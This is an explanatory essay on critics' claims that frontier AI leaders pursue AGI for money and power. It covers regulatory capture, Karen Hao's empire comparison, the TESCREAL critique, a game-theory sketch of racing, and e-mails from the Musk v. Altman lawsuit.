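# Power, money and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence: the critics' case about motives

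## What do critics mean when they call AGI a project of power and money?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people can. A few companies are spending enormous sums to build it, and their leaders say that it will cure diseases, end poverty and speed up science. Many critics do not believe them, or think that what the leaders believe hardly matters. When these critics call AGI a project of power and money, they mean that it enriches and empowers the people who own it, and that the talk of benefiting humanity is either a cover or something the leaders have talked themselves into. When these leaders ask governments to regulate AI, the critics see an attempt to write the rules in the companies' favour.

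Five companies come up often in this argument: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under Sam Altman; Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis; Anthropic, the maker of Claude, under Dario Amodei; Elon Musk's xAI; and Mark Zuckerberg's Meta. People call them frontier AI companies because they build the most capable general models.

The companies pursuing AGI do not share one definition of it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, sets a higher bar by requiring all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. A machine could take over most paid work and still fall short of that. Zuckerberg has admitted that he has no short definition, and a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by the profit it could make. Hanna and Bender (2025),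 in *The Myth of AGI*, take this looseness as a sign that each definition suits whoever wrote it. They have a point, at least in that a company can declare AGI near or distant as it finds convenient when there is no agreed definition.

### The case the developers make

OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". In its charter, the company says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare AI to the electrification of rural America and want to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". According to Mocle (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, Altman has also claimed that the technology will solve climate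 change and global poverty. Mocle, who works for a nonprofit that campaigns for corporate accountability, doubts this because she thinks those problems persist through a lack of political will rather than a lack of intelligence.

Hassabis has the strongest example of AI's benefits in DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Over 3 million researchers use it, and the work won him a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he expects cures for major diseases and new sources of energy, among other advances, in the next 10 to 15 years. Critics such as Mocle admire AlphaFold too, but it is a tool built for one task, and several critics want the industry to build more tools like it instead of pursuing AGI.

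Amodei's account is the most personal. His father died in 2006 of a rare illness that killed half its patients. Within four years, a new treatment allowed doctors to cure it 95% of the time. Amodei, then a graduate student, moved from theoretical physics to biology, found the subject's complexity "beyond human scale", and came to see AI as the only technology that might cope with it. A former girlfriend described the effect of the death in much the same way in Big Technology's 2025 profile, *The Making of Dario Amodei*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that he survived an early-stage cancer that no doctor could have treated fifty years ago. His change of field is decent evidence of sincerity, since he made it years before anyone could make a fortune from AI, but it is weaker evidence about his later motives as chief executive of a company that had raised nearly $20 billion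 by mid-2025.

The humanitarian case for AGI includes an argument for acquiring money and power, which complicates the critics' claim. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected to need "substantial resources" and had to be at the cutting edge, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Amodei argues that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Most of what the companies visibly do fits either motive, because people who accept this reasoning and people who just want to be rich and important will all raise billions, race for the lead and court politicians.

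### Three accusations that need different evidence

A motive claim is a claim about what particular leaders want. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made one in 2025 when he said of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "He believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it." Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. Huang had a commercial interest in the dispute, since Nvidia sells advanced chips and Amodei had been calling for limits on their export to China. But Amodei makes motive claims too. In explaining why he left OpenAI in December 2020, he says that a company's leaders must be "people whose motivations are sincere".

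Public statements are weak evidence of motives, because a sincere leader and a schemer would make the same ones. Private letters, diaries and messages are better evidence, especially if the writer expected them to stay private. So are choices that require personal sacrifice. Amodei has asked for "more people willing to go against their interest", which is a fair test for everyone, including him. The charge weakens if a leader gives up money or control when the mission requires it, and strengthens if he or she keeps both and neglects the mission.

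The structural version of the criticism is that investors, competition and costs push a company toward profit and power whatever its leaders want. The columnist Parmy Olson argued this in a March 2025 piece that the Taipei Times carried. She observed that DeepMind had removed material on health research and new energy from its website and become more focused on products. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit "free from financial obligations", had taken about $13 billion from Microsoft. The leaders mostly concede that the pressure exists. Hassabis writes that the field is "locked in" a commercial and geopolitical race, Altman and Pachocki find the incentives "hard to escape", and Amodei warns of a race to the bottom.

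They do not concede that the pressure prevails. The critics' case would be stronger if companies with very different leaders came to behave alike, or if legal limits on profit gave way once a company needed capital. An OpenAI spokesperson supplied a little of this evidence, perhaps unintentionally, by telling Big Technology that the company's decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic". The case would be weaker if a limit held for years despite costing its company a lot of money.

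Functional claims are about what talk of AGI achieves, such as raising money or winning authority, whether or not anyone intends it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed the climate costs of AI because he said AGI had the best chance of solving climate change. Evidence for a functional claim would include investors who provide money, or officials who decline to act, and who cite future AGI as their reason. The claim would be weaker if investment followed present revenue and flowed as freely to firms that never mention AGI.

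The institute also argues that AI models are shallow and their promised powers largely mythical, but that argument is less convincing now. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July 2026 a White House that publicly opposed regulation had twice stepped in to restrict or delay access to frontier models because it feared what they could do in cyberattacks. The functional claim doesn't depend on the models being shallow, because a technology that works can still make an effective sales pitch, and the leader making the pitch can be sincere.

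### Regulatory capture

The accusation about regulation comes from the economic theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules or regulators to serve its interests over the public's. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the theory in 1971 in *The theory of economic regulation*, arguing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

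Stigler began with American oil refiners, who had obtained import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. He argued that refiners didn't ask for cash because new firms would enter the industry to claim a share of it. More generally, he claimed that any industry with enough political power will try to use the state to control entry. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

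Voters put up with this because each of them loses too little to bother finding out. In an essay that Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues published in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, the economist Sam Peltzman explains that a small group of producers with a lot at stake will inform itself, organise and lobby, unlike a large group of consumers. The same might happen with AI. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups would find much harder. Economists call such a hurdle a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or rule that established firms can bear but newcomers cannot.

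The theory fits AI less well than the critics tend to assume. Peltzman thinks that industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation and that their influence takes effect once the regulator exists. Companies that ask for a regulator are therefore somewhat unusual, and either foresight or good faith could explain the request. Cary Coglianese, writing for ProMarket, considers Stigler's famous line an overclaim. In Stigler's own data, the biggest firms did not do best. The oil quotas came to 11.4% of daily input for the smallest refiners and 3.8% for the largest, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and AI start-ups also have powerful allies.

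### The critics, and what they would do about it

Some of those friends are the investors and free-market critics who press the charge of regulatory capture hardest. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, compares the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, as Fortune (2023) reported. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was ruining America, and bootleggers stood to get rich from the ban. The Baptists were sincere, so on this account capture doesn't require a conspiracy. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, writes in Hardcore Software's *Regulatory Capture* that a well-positioned company that "begs for regulation" is attempting such capture. David Sacks, as the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch,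 2025).

The AI Now Institute argues in *Artificial Power* that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". Drawing on its co-founder Meredith Whittaker, the institute argues that ever-larger models favour the few firms that already control data and computing. The journalist Karen Hao argues in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman* that Altman chose a nonprofit form and a noble mission to attract talent and goodwill. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the drive for AGI can be traced to eugenics and that the people building AGI use the language of safety to evade accountability. The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, Gebru's colleague at the DAIR research institute, see AGI as a vague promise that lets executives collect billions.

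Other critics fear AI itself and do not trust these companies with it. They worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky fears that developers will build a superhuman machine too quickly for anyone to control it. Hanna and Bender dismiss him as a believer in a "big robot superintelligence". Some people with these fears worked inside the companies. Hao describes relentless clashes at OpenAI between "boomers" and "doomers" over how fast to build and release. Amodei's group left after one such clash and now runs a frontier company that faces the same suspicions.

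These critics would agree that the leaders' stated reasons deserve distrust, but they would agree on very little else. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen wants big AI companies to build "as fast and aggressively as they can", provided the government does not shield them from competitors. Sinofsky suggests in *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) that existing laws may already deal with many of the risks. In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute defends regulation against what it calls an "aggressive narrative attack". Gebru and Torres urge researchers to drop AGI and work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Those who fear catastrophe generally want development to slow down or stop.

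Sacks blames Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy", while Hanna and Bender complain that promises of AGI helped to motivate a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. These critics are making different accusations, so their claims don't corroborate each other.

### Timeline, 2010 to 2026

- 2010: Hassabis co-founded DeepMind with AGI as its goal.
- January 2014: Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google. The sale alarmed Musk so much, Fortune reports, that he decided to launch a rival with Altman.
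- 2015: Altman, Musk and others founded that rival, OpenAI, as a nonprofit.
- April 2018: OpenAI published its charter, which The Next Web covered in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018).
- 2019: OpenAI set up a company with a cap on investors' returns, "in particular to raise more capital", as Brockman and Sutskever put it in *The OpenAI Mission*.
- December 2020: Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI. They started Anthropic the next year.
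- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google responded in 2023 by merging its two AI research units under Hassabis.
- 2023: Altman warned Congress about the dangers of AI, and Andreessen published his essay against regulation.
- January 2025: Altman joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure.
- October 2025: Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.
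- June and July 2026: Altman, Amodei and Hassabis each published proposals for regulating frontier AI, within about five weeks of one another.
- September 2026: Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities.

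## Do the leaders want money, control, or what they say they want?

According to Ben Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the idea and Hassabis did so more cautiously. That same week, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026) that the race to invest in computing power was speeding up.

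There are at least five possible reasons why people keep building a technology while warning about it and asking everyone to slow down. They may want to get rich, or to control something they expect to decide the future. They may hold a creed that makes building AGI a duty. They may be in a race that no competitor can leave unless the others do too. Or they may mean well, but repeatedly convince themselves that what suits them is also what the world needs.

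### Money

If the leaders mainly want to get rich, their message should change when they need money from different people. Fortune (2026) reported something like this in August. Amodei had predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, but he had begun to call it a multiplier of output instead. Altman had changed his message in a similar way, "as both companies head for IPOs" (their first sales of shares to the public).

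A month later, though, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, which is an odd request from someone about to sell shares in a fast-growing company. A cynic can answer that calling a product dangerous enough to need slowing makes it sound like a good investment. But messages aren't evidence of greed if a softer one and a harsher one both count as signs of it.

Cowen thinks it "too cynical" to explain the leaders' behaviour by money alone, since each of them already has plenty. But rich people often keep trying to get richer, which weakens his argument. The private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, is a better place to look for a desire for wealth than any public change of tone.

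### Control, and the comparison with empires

The best-known version of the control explanation is Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), which draws on about 300 interviews, including interviews with about 90 current and former OpenAI people. Altman refused to speak to her. Hao told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that she first meant to write about the AI industry as a new form of empire, and chose OpenAI as the way to tell that story. She now treats each company as its own empire, because empires justified themselves by claiming to be morally better than other empires.

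In the Masters of Scale interview *How today’s AI giants mirror global empires of the past*, Hao begins her comparison with resources. Empires took things that did not belong to them, then reinterpreted the rules to make it seem they had always owned them. She argues that AI companies do this with data. They collect writing, art and photographs from the internet and call it fair use, although the creators never agreed to help train a system that might compete with them for work.

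OpenAI needed a filter to stop its models producing vile text, and an outsourcing firm called Sama hired Kenyan workers to read and classify examples. One of them, Mophat Okinyi, had a quota of 15,000 pieces of sexual content a month. Hao puts the pay for such work at about $2 an hour, while OpenAI's researchers received pay packages worth a million dollars or more. She adds that AGI, as OpenAI defines it, would outperform people at most paid work and so weaken the bargaining position of workers everywhere.

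Empires also controlled what people could know about them. The companies can pay enough to draw leading researchers out of universities, and Hao compares the result to a world in which oil and gas companies employed most climate scientists. She says the companies censor inconvenient research, so the public gets a poor picture of the technology's limits.

Finally, Hao says that every empire needs a worse empire to compare itself with. The British thought themselves better than the Dutch, and the French better than the British. For OpenAI, the evil empire was first Google and, Hao says, is now increasingly China. Hao calls this a civilising mission, in which humanity goes to heaven if the good empire gets AGI first and to hell if the evil one does. In the passage from her book that the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* reprints, she gives more space to empires' racist ideas of their own superiority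 and doesn't mention control of knowledge, which she stresses in interviews.

Someone who wanted control above all would give up money before control, and would find a new reason to win whenever the old one no longer applied. Hao's best evidence for this motive is that OpenAI's enemies have changed over time. She also points to a 2013 blog post in which Altman repeated the saying that "the most successful people build religions" and added that the best way to build one is to found a company. That sounds more like a wish for influence than for wealth. But OpenAI's enemies may have changed because its competitors did. Google had bought DeepMind the year before OpenAI began, and Chinese companies became serious rivals later.

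Hao overstates the comparison when she says, as The Creative Process quotes her, that these companies operate "exactly like empires of old". Old empires took land by force, whereas most people who use ChatGPT signed up for it. Seattle University's *Living Within the Empire of AI* notes that forerunners of the modern nation-state built the old empires, and an AI company has a state above it that can tax it, sue it or hold up its products. Hao answers with the example of the British East India Company, which began by trading in India, turned economic leverage into political leverage, and ended up ruling much of the subcontinent with the Crown's backing. She thinks American AI companies and the American government are using each other in the same way. But the East India Company came to rule largely because it had its own army.

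Hao herself names speed as a difference. She told The Intercept (2026) that British power moved at the pace of ships, while AI companies can make dozens of decisions in an hour that affect billions of people. The construction shocks her most. Altman has said he aims to build 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033 at a cost of about $10 trillion, while New York City uses 5.5 gigawatts on average. Hao believes AI does not need infrastructure on this scale. If she is right, a wish for dominance would be a natural explanation for building it. Even then, the companies had a competitive reason to build. Kevin Roose, a journalist whose book *The AGI Chronicles* came out in October 2026, describes Hassabis as deeply sceptical that ever-larger models were the way forward. In VandeHei's summary of the story (*How to think about the AI gods*, 2026), Altman and Amodei bet on larger models and took substantial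 early leads.

The book's most striking example of resource-taking was also wrong. Hao wrote that a data centre Google proposed for Cerrillos, in Chile, would use more than 1,000 times as much water as the town's roughly 88,000 residents. Andy Masley challenged the figure in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, and Hao (2025) traced it to a Chilean government document that mislabelled cubic metres as litres. Her corrected figures are 5.33 billion litres a year for the data centre and 5.10 billion for the residents, a ratio of 1.045. Masley puts the ratio at about 0.22. Hao assumes that Google would draw the most water its permit would allow, all year round, and argues that any discount would be guesswork. A data centre that could use as much water as the town is still a serious matter for its residents, especially in a drought, but the first edition claimed far more than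 that.

A larger problem is that Hao's four parallels mostly describe what the companies do, and a company that only wanted profit would do nearly all of it. Free data and cheap labour raise margins. Clothing companies also underpay people in poor countries, and people don't usually take that as a sign that they want power. Rana el Kaliouby, who interviewed Hao for Masters of Scale, hired her own company's data workers in Cairo as full-time employees with health benefits, and Hao agreed that other companies could do the same. Their choice not to is good evidence that they like to keep costs down, but it isn't much evidence about whether Altman wants an empire.

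### Ideology

The leaders may be acting on sincere beliefs. DAIR presents the paper by Gebru and Torres, published in *First Monday* in April 2024, as an answer to why anyone would pursue AGI at the $7 trillion price that DAIR attributes to Altman. Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit to seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, people in these movements believe that humans should use technology to exceed their biological limits, that machines will soon surpass human minds, that intelligence should spread through space, and that we should give great weight today to the interests of the enormous numbers of people who may live in the future. Few people hold all of these beliefs. "Rationalism" here means an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky, not the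 school of philosophy.

Gebru and Torres trace the movements behind AGI to eugenics. Eugenicists in early twentieth-century Britain and America wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading British eugenicist, promoted the word "transhumanism" for the idea that humanity could transcend itself. In the late 1980s a movement took up the idea, with genetic engineering, brain implants and uploaded minds in place of selective breeding. In their account, the other movements grew out of this one or shared its members, money and hopes, and AGI became the means of creating utopia. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements also inherited racism, ableism and a habit of ranking people by intelligence, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups.

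In *Gods and Demons* (2025), her book's chapter on effective altruism, Hao describes one way a creed like this could lead someone to build a company. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and they rely on expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. In 2013 William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, used it to compare working for a charity with getting rich and donating. He supposed that a rich donor could pay for two charity workers at organisations ten times as effective as the one the donor would have joined, which makes 20 units of good. He also supposed that half of the good done in the charity job would have happened anyway, which leaves half a unit. On these assumptions, getting rich and donating does 40 times as much good.

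These numbers are arbitrary, as Hao says, but someone who accepts the argument no longer has to choose between being good and being rich. The same arithmetic supports a focus on AI risk. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a trillion future lives is an expected loss of a million lives, so even an unlikely catastrophe can outrank a present disease. People acted on this reasoning. Funding for AI safety research linked to the movement passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Online forums urged adherents to take jobs at AI companies, especially those that seemed to need watching, such as OpenAI and DeepMind.

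If ideology drives the leaders, they should have held their beliefs before the money came and should keep them when they become inconvenient. The first prediction holds up fairly well. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the leaders who warn of catastrophe did so before they had AI companies.

Critics of the term TESCREAL usually object that it groups people who disagree about nearly everything that matters here. The "C" is there mainly because of Goertzel's writings on cosmism, and the "R" refers to Yudkowsky's followers. Yudkowsky thinks that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die. Goertzel calls that thesis "extremely incorrect". Effective altruism also provoked a rival movement, effective accelerationism, which began largely as a joke mocking it and holds that people have a moral duty to make technology advance as fast as possible.

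Hao replies that the two camps are "preaching from the same bible". Both treat AGI as close to inevitable, focus on the distant future, and claim the moral authority to keep AI in the hands of people like themselves. This is a fair description of some of them, and it may explain why they all care so much, but it can't explain the decision to build AGI. Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop, Amodei wants to develop AI quickly while holding back its use, and the accelerationists want nothing to slow it down, so you can't predict what someone will do from their membership in the bundle.

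A separate weakness of the eugenics claim is that an idea's origin gives you a reason to check whether the old attitudes survive, but doesn't prove that they do. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics in the service of eugenics, and nobody concludes that a statistician today is a eugenicist. Globaia, which published a guide to the seven movements, cautions that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these movements, and that the paper's claim concerns the ideologies driving the race. That makes the claim easier to defend but less useful for judging any particular leader.

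The science writer Adam Becker covers much of the same ground in *More Everything Forever* (2025), with less weight on ancestry. He argues that Silicon Valley's favourite futures rest on poor science, and that billionaires like these futures because they reduce the world's problems to technology and make growing a company a moral duty. His version better explains the disagreements among believers, because they needn't share a doctrine as long as each holds a belief that happens to make the business look good.

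### Rivalry and mistrust

In the simplest account of competition, a company has to keep up or lose customers. *Can Humanity Survive AI* describes AI companies that see themselves as racing to build the most powerful systems they can, without a workable plan for understanding those systems, and "cutting corners on safety to win more market share".

Cowen, working from an early copy of Roose's book, takes its major theme to be the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk, each of whom believes that "the others cannot be trusted" with very powerful AI. In Cowen's reading, each sincerely thinks the world would be best off if his own company won. So Cowen believes the leaders when they say their motives are altruistic, even though winning would also serve their selfish interests. He thinks they want power, in the general sense of being able to get things done, and see their own power and the public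 good as much the same thing. He also thinks they worry about safety, but worry more about somebody else building very powerful AI first.

According to VandeHei's summary of Roose, Amodei used to give every new employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard urged his colleagues to keep it secret. Then, fearing that Germany would get the bomb first, he drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that led to the Manhattan Project. He later fought to restrain the bomb's use. In the same summary, Altman is a salesman who can work out what people want and give it to them, or appear to, and many former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things. VandeHei calls what Altman himself wants "the mystery". Hassabis thought that scientists and world leaders would oversee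 the development of AI in a laboratory and show it to the public once they had solved the big problems, but he now has to sprint in a race he didn't want.

Other reporting supports the mistrust. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao writes that Amodei saw Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal, and his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, as a danger to humanity. Mistrust also explains why the number of competing labs grew. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google with AGI, and Amodei's group did not trust OpenAI with it, so each group started a new lab and added a competitor to the race that worried them.

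Hassabis is the best evidence that competition overrides what a leader wants, because he apparently wanted something quite different from the others and ended up doing much the same. But we can only compare leaders who were willing to race, since anyone who flatly refused would not be running a frontier company today. Cowen is also too quick to infer sincerity from mistrust, because a person can truly distrust his rivals and also enjoy being in charge.

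An invented example shows how far mistrust can go by itself. Two leaders each run an AI company, and neither cares about money or status. Each can race or slow down, and each judges the result only by how good the world would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both see the choice like this:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| I slow down | 70 | 30 |
| I race | 90 | 50 |

Each leader thinks the best outcome is to be alone in the lead and free to be careful, and the worst is for the rival to be in that position. Suppose each leader scores racing at 90 and slowing down at 70 if the rival slows down, and racing at 50 and slowing down at 30 if the rival races. Racing scores 20 points higher either way, so both leaders race, however likely they think the rival is to slow down. Both end up with 50, when they could have had 70 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this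 a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither leader is greedy.

Now suppose that the two leaders care only about their own fortunes, and that the same numbers stand for profits. They would race too. They would also sign an enforceable agreement to slow down as gladly as the altruists would, because it would raise each leader's profit from 50 to 70. Companies often make more money when they agree not to compete. So we can't tell whether leaders are motivated by greed or mistrust from the fact that they race, or from their calls for everyone to slow down together.

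A change in trust would separate the altruists from the leaders who want profits. If an inspector convinced each altruist that the rival was just as careful, it would no longer matter to them which company was alone in front, so both the 90 and the 30 would become 60, halfway between. Slowing down would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, giving 70 rather than 60 if the rival slowed down and 60 rather than 50 if the rival raced. The inspector's report would change nothing for the leaders who want profits, because they lose just as much by coming second to a careful rival as to a careless one.

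Cowen's own test is spending on computing power, which he calls "the real variable to watch". This is a good test of whether anybody is slowing down but a poor test of motives, since all five explanations predict heavy spending. Cowen is also calmer than Roose, his source. He sees ordinary competition at higher stakes than usual, thinks of Adam Smith, and hopes that the companies roughly tie. Roose ends worried that "we are running out of time" to align the machines with human values (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 2026).

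### Good intentions that bend

Goertzel, who has worked on AGI since before the field had that name, finds "sincere worry" in Amodei's call for a slowdown, mixed with "crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism. In his account, evolution gave people selfish drives, which helped individuals, and generous ones, which helped their groups. The two seldom clashed badly in a small band where everyone knew one another, but in a society of millions, what is good for one person and what is good for everyone diverge. To avoid the pain of noticing this, he says, people convince themselves that they are balancing the two much better than they are.

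Many biologists dispute the part about group selection, but the argument doesn't need it, since few people would deny that self-deception exists. Goertzel also has an interest here, as he leads an AGI effort that competes with these companies. He thinks of evil as something that happens to people and organisations under pressure, not as a type of person. To his credit, he includes himself, and reports that he has been grandiose more than once.

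Self-deception fits the facts, perhaps too easily, since it allows for both real sacrifices and selfish ones presented as noble, and could apply to anyone. It also weakens the best evidence, which is what people write in private. A schemer's diary would reveal his motives, but people who have deceived themselves will give the same noble reasons in private as in public. Their self-deception should show instead in the direction of their mistakes. Over many close calls, a person with biased judgement will almost never decide against his own interest, as an honest person sometimes would, and will have a good reason each time.

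### Conduct that would tell them apart

A leader can have several of these motives at once, and they can change over the years, so no single act will prove what a leader wants. But some conduct is much better evidence of motive than raising money or racing to build AGI.

- Helping a careful rival that is ahead. OpenAI's charter promises this. A leader moved by mistrust could do it once convinced that the rival was careful, but one who wanted money or control would always find something wrong with the rival.
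- Sharing safety methods with competitors. In the invented example, a method that makes everyone's AI safer improves every outcome for an altruist, even one who is racing flat out. A leader who wanted profit would rather sell it or keep it as an advantage.
- What happens when the feared rival falls behind. Szilard pushed for the bomb out of fear of Germany and tried to restrain its use once Germany was beaten. If a leader names a new enemy each time, Hao's explanation gains.
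- Choosing between money and command. A founder who wants wealth will give up voting power for a better price, and one who wants control will take a worse price to keep the votes. A founder who puts the mission first should be willing to lose either, and what companies did with their promised limits on profit is a test of this.
- Accepting a check that binds one's own company first, such as an outside body with the power to stop a release. Support for rules that fall equally on everyone, or mainly on others, is much weaker evidence.
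- Keeping to a belief after it stops paying. A believer will go on warning about a danger when the warnings drive customers away, and will turn down profitable work that the creed forbids.
- What happens when a company changes its leader. If someone of a very different character takes over and the company carries on as before, then competition and investors are probably doing most of the work.

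## What did OpenAI's founders write and say in private?

Outsiders rarely see how the leaders of an AI company talk privately when money and control are at stake, but they can in OpenAI's case because Elon Musk sued it. He accused Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI of turning a charity he had funded into a business, and he accused Microsoft, which had invested billions, of helping them. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Through discovery, the pretrial process in which each side must hand over relevant documents, Musk's lawyers obtained e-mails, text messages and the private journal of Brockman, OpenAI's president.

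### The lawsuit

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and dropped that case in June, a day before a hearing. He sued again in federal court in August and eventually made 26 claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them and Musk abandoned others, so only two went to trial, as Fortune (2026) reported. The central one was breach of charitable trust. Musk had donated about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and he argued that he gave it on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI's lawyers said there were no conditions. Musk wanted up to $134 billion in damages, payable to OpenAI's charitable arm, and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

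The judge quoted the journal at length in her January 2026 ruling, which FindLaw publishes as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She decided that there was a real dispute for a jury to hear, but not who was right. At that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the way that most favours the side asking for a trial, which was Musk's. One of his lawyers, Marc Toberoff, said the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, but that overstates what she decided.

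### Mission and recruitment, 2015 and 2016

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with a May 2015 message from Altman to Musk that raises much of what they later quarrelled over. Altman thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the people working on it would "get startup-like compensation if it works".

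A month later Altman proposed giving researchers shares in the companies backed by his start-up programme, Y Combinator, so that their wealth would be "uncorrelated to what they build". This was a sensible guard against the conflict of interest critics now complain about. He also wanted himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires to govern the technology. When it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk answered, "Agree on all". So a plan to keep AGI out of Google's hands would have left the hardest decisions to five very rich men.

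Altman added that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". He wrote this in private, before OpenAI existed or had a lead to protect, which counts a little against the idea that he took up regulation later as a business tactic. But he was also trying to win over Musk, who was worried about AI.

The founders' private messages partly support Karen Hao's claim that the nonprofit form and the noble mission served to attract talent, though most of the evidence comes from people other than Altman. When the founders were drafting their launch announcement, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" once AI got closer, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup", which fits poorly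 with his later claim that he had given his money on condition that OpenAI be open source.

None of this proves that the founders didn't believe in the mission, since a sincere belief can also help with hiring. And the early staff did give up money. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 a year each, and raised this by $100,000 the day after the launch. Brockman noted that Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million.

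### The struggle for control in 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they needed far more money than donors would give. Sutskever guessed that AGI would take up to $10 billion in hardware. After a meeting in July, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". In August an OpenAI system beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called the win "the triggering event" and wrote that it was time for the next step.

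Musk rejected the first proposal for a for-profit company, which split the shares equally between him, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Brockman testified that Musk told the others they were great but that he could start another AI company tomorrow: "One tweet is all it takes" (Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares. On 13 September he proposed a board on which he could appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would "change quickly", because the board would grow to perhaps 16 members, leaving him with a quarter of the votes. However, he also proposed that nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore have kept a newcomer out,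 so Musk, with four, could have stopped the board from growing and kept control.

OpenAI (2024) published a record showing that Musk's wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies for the purpose two days later.

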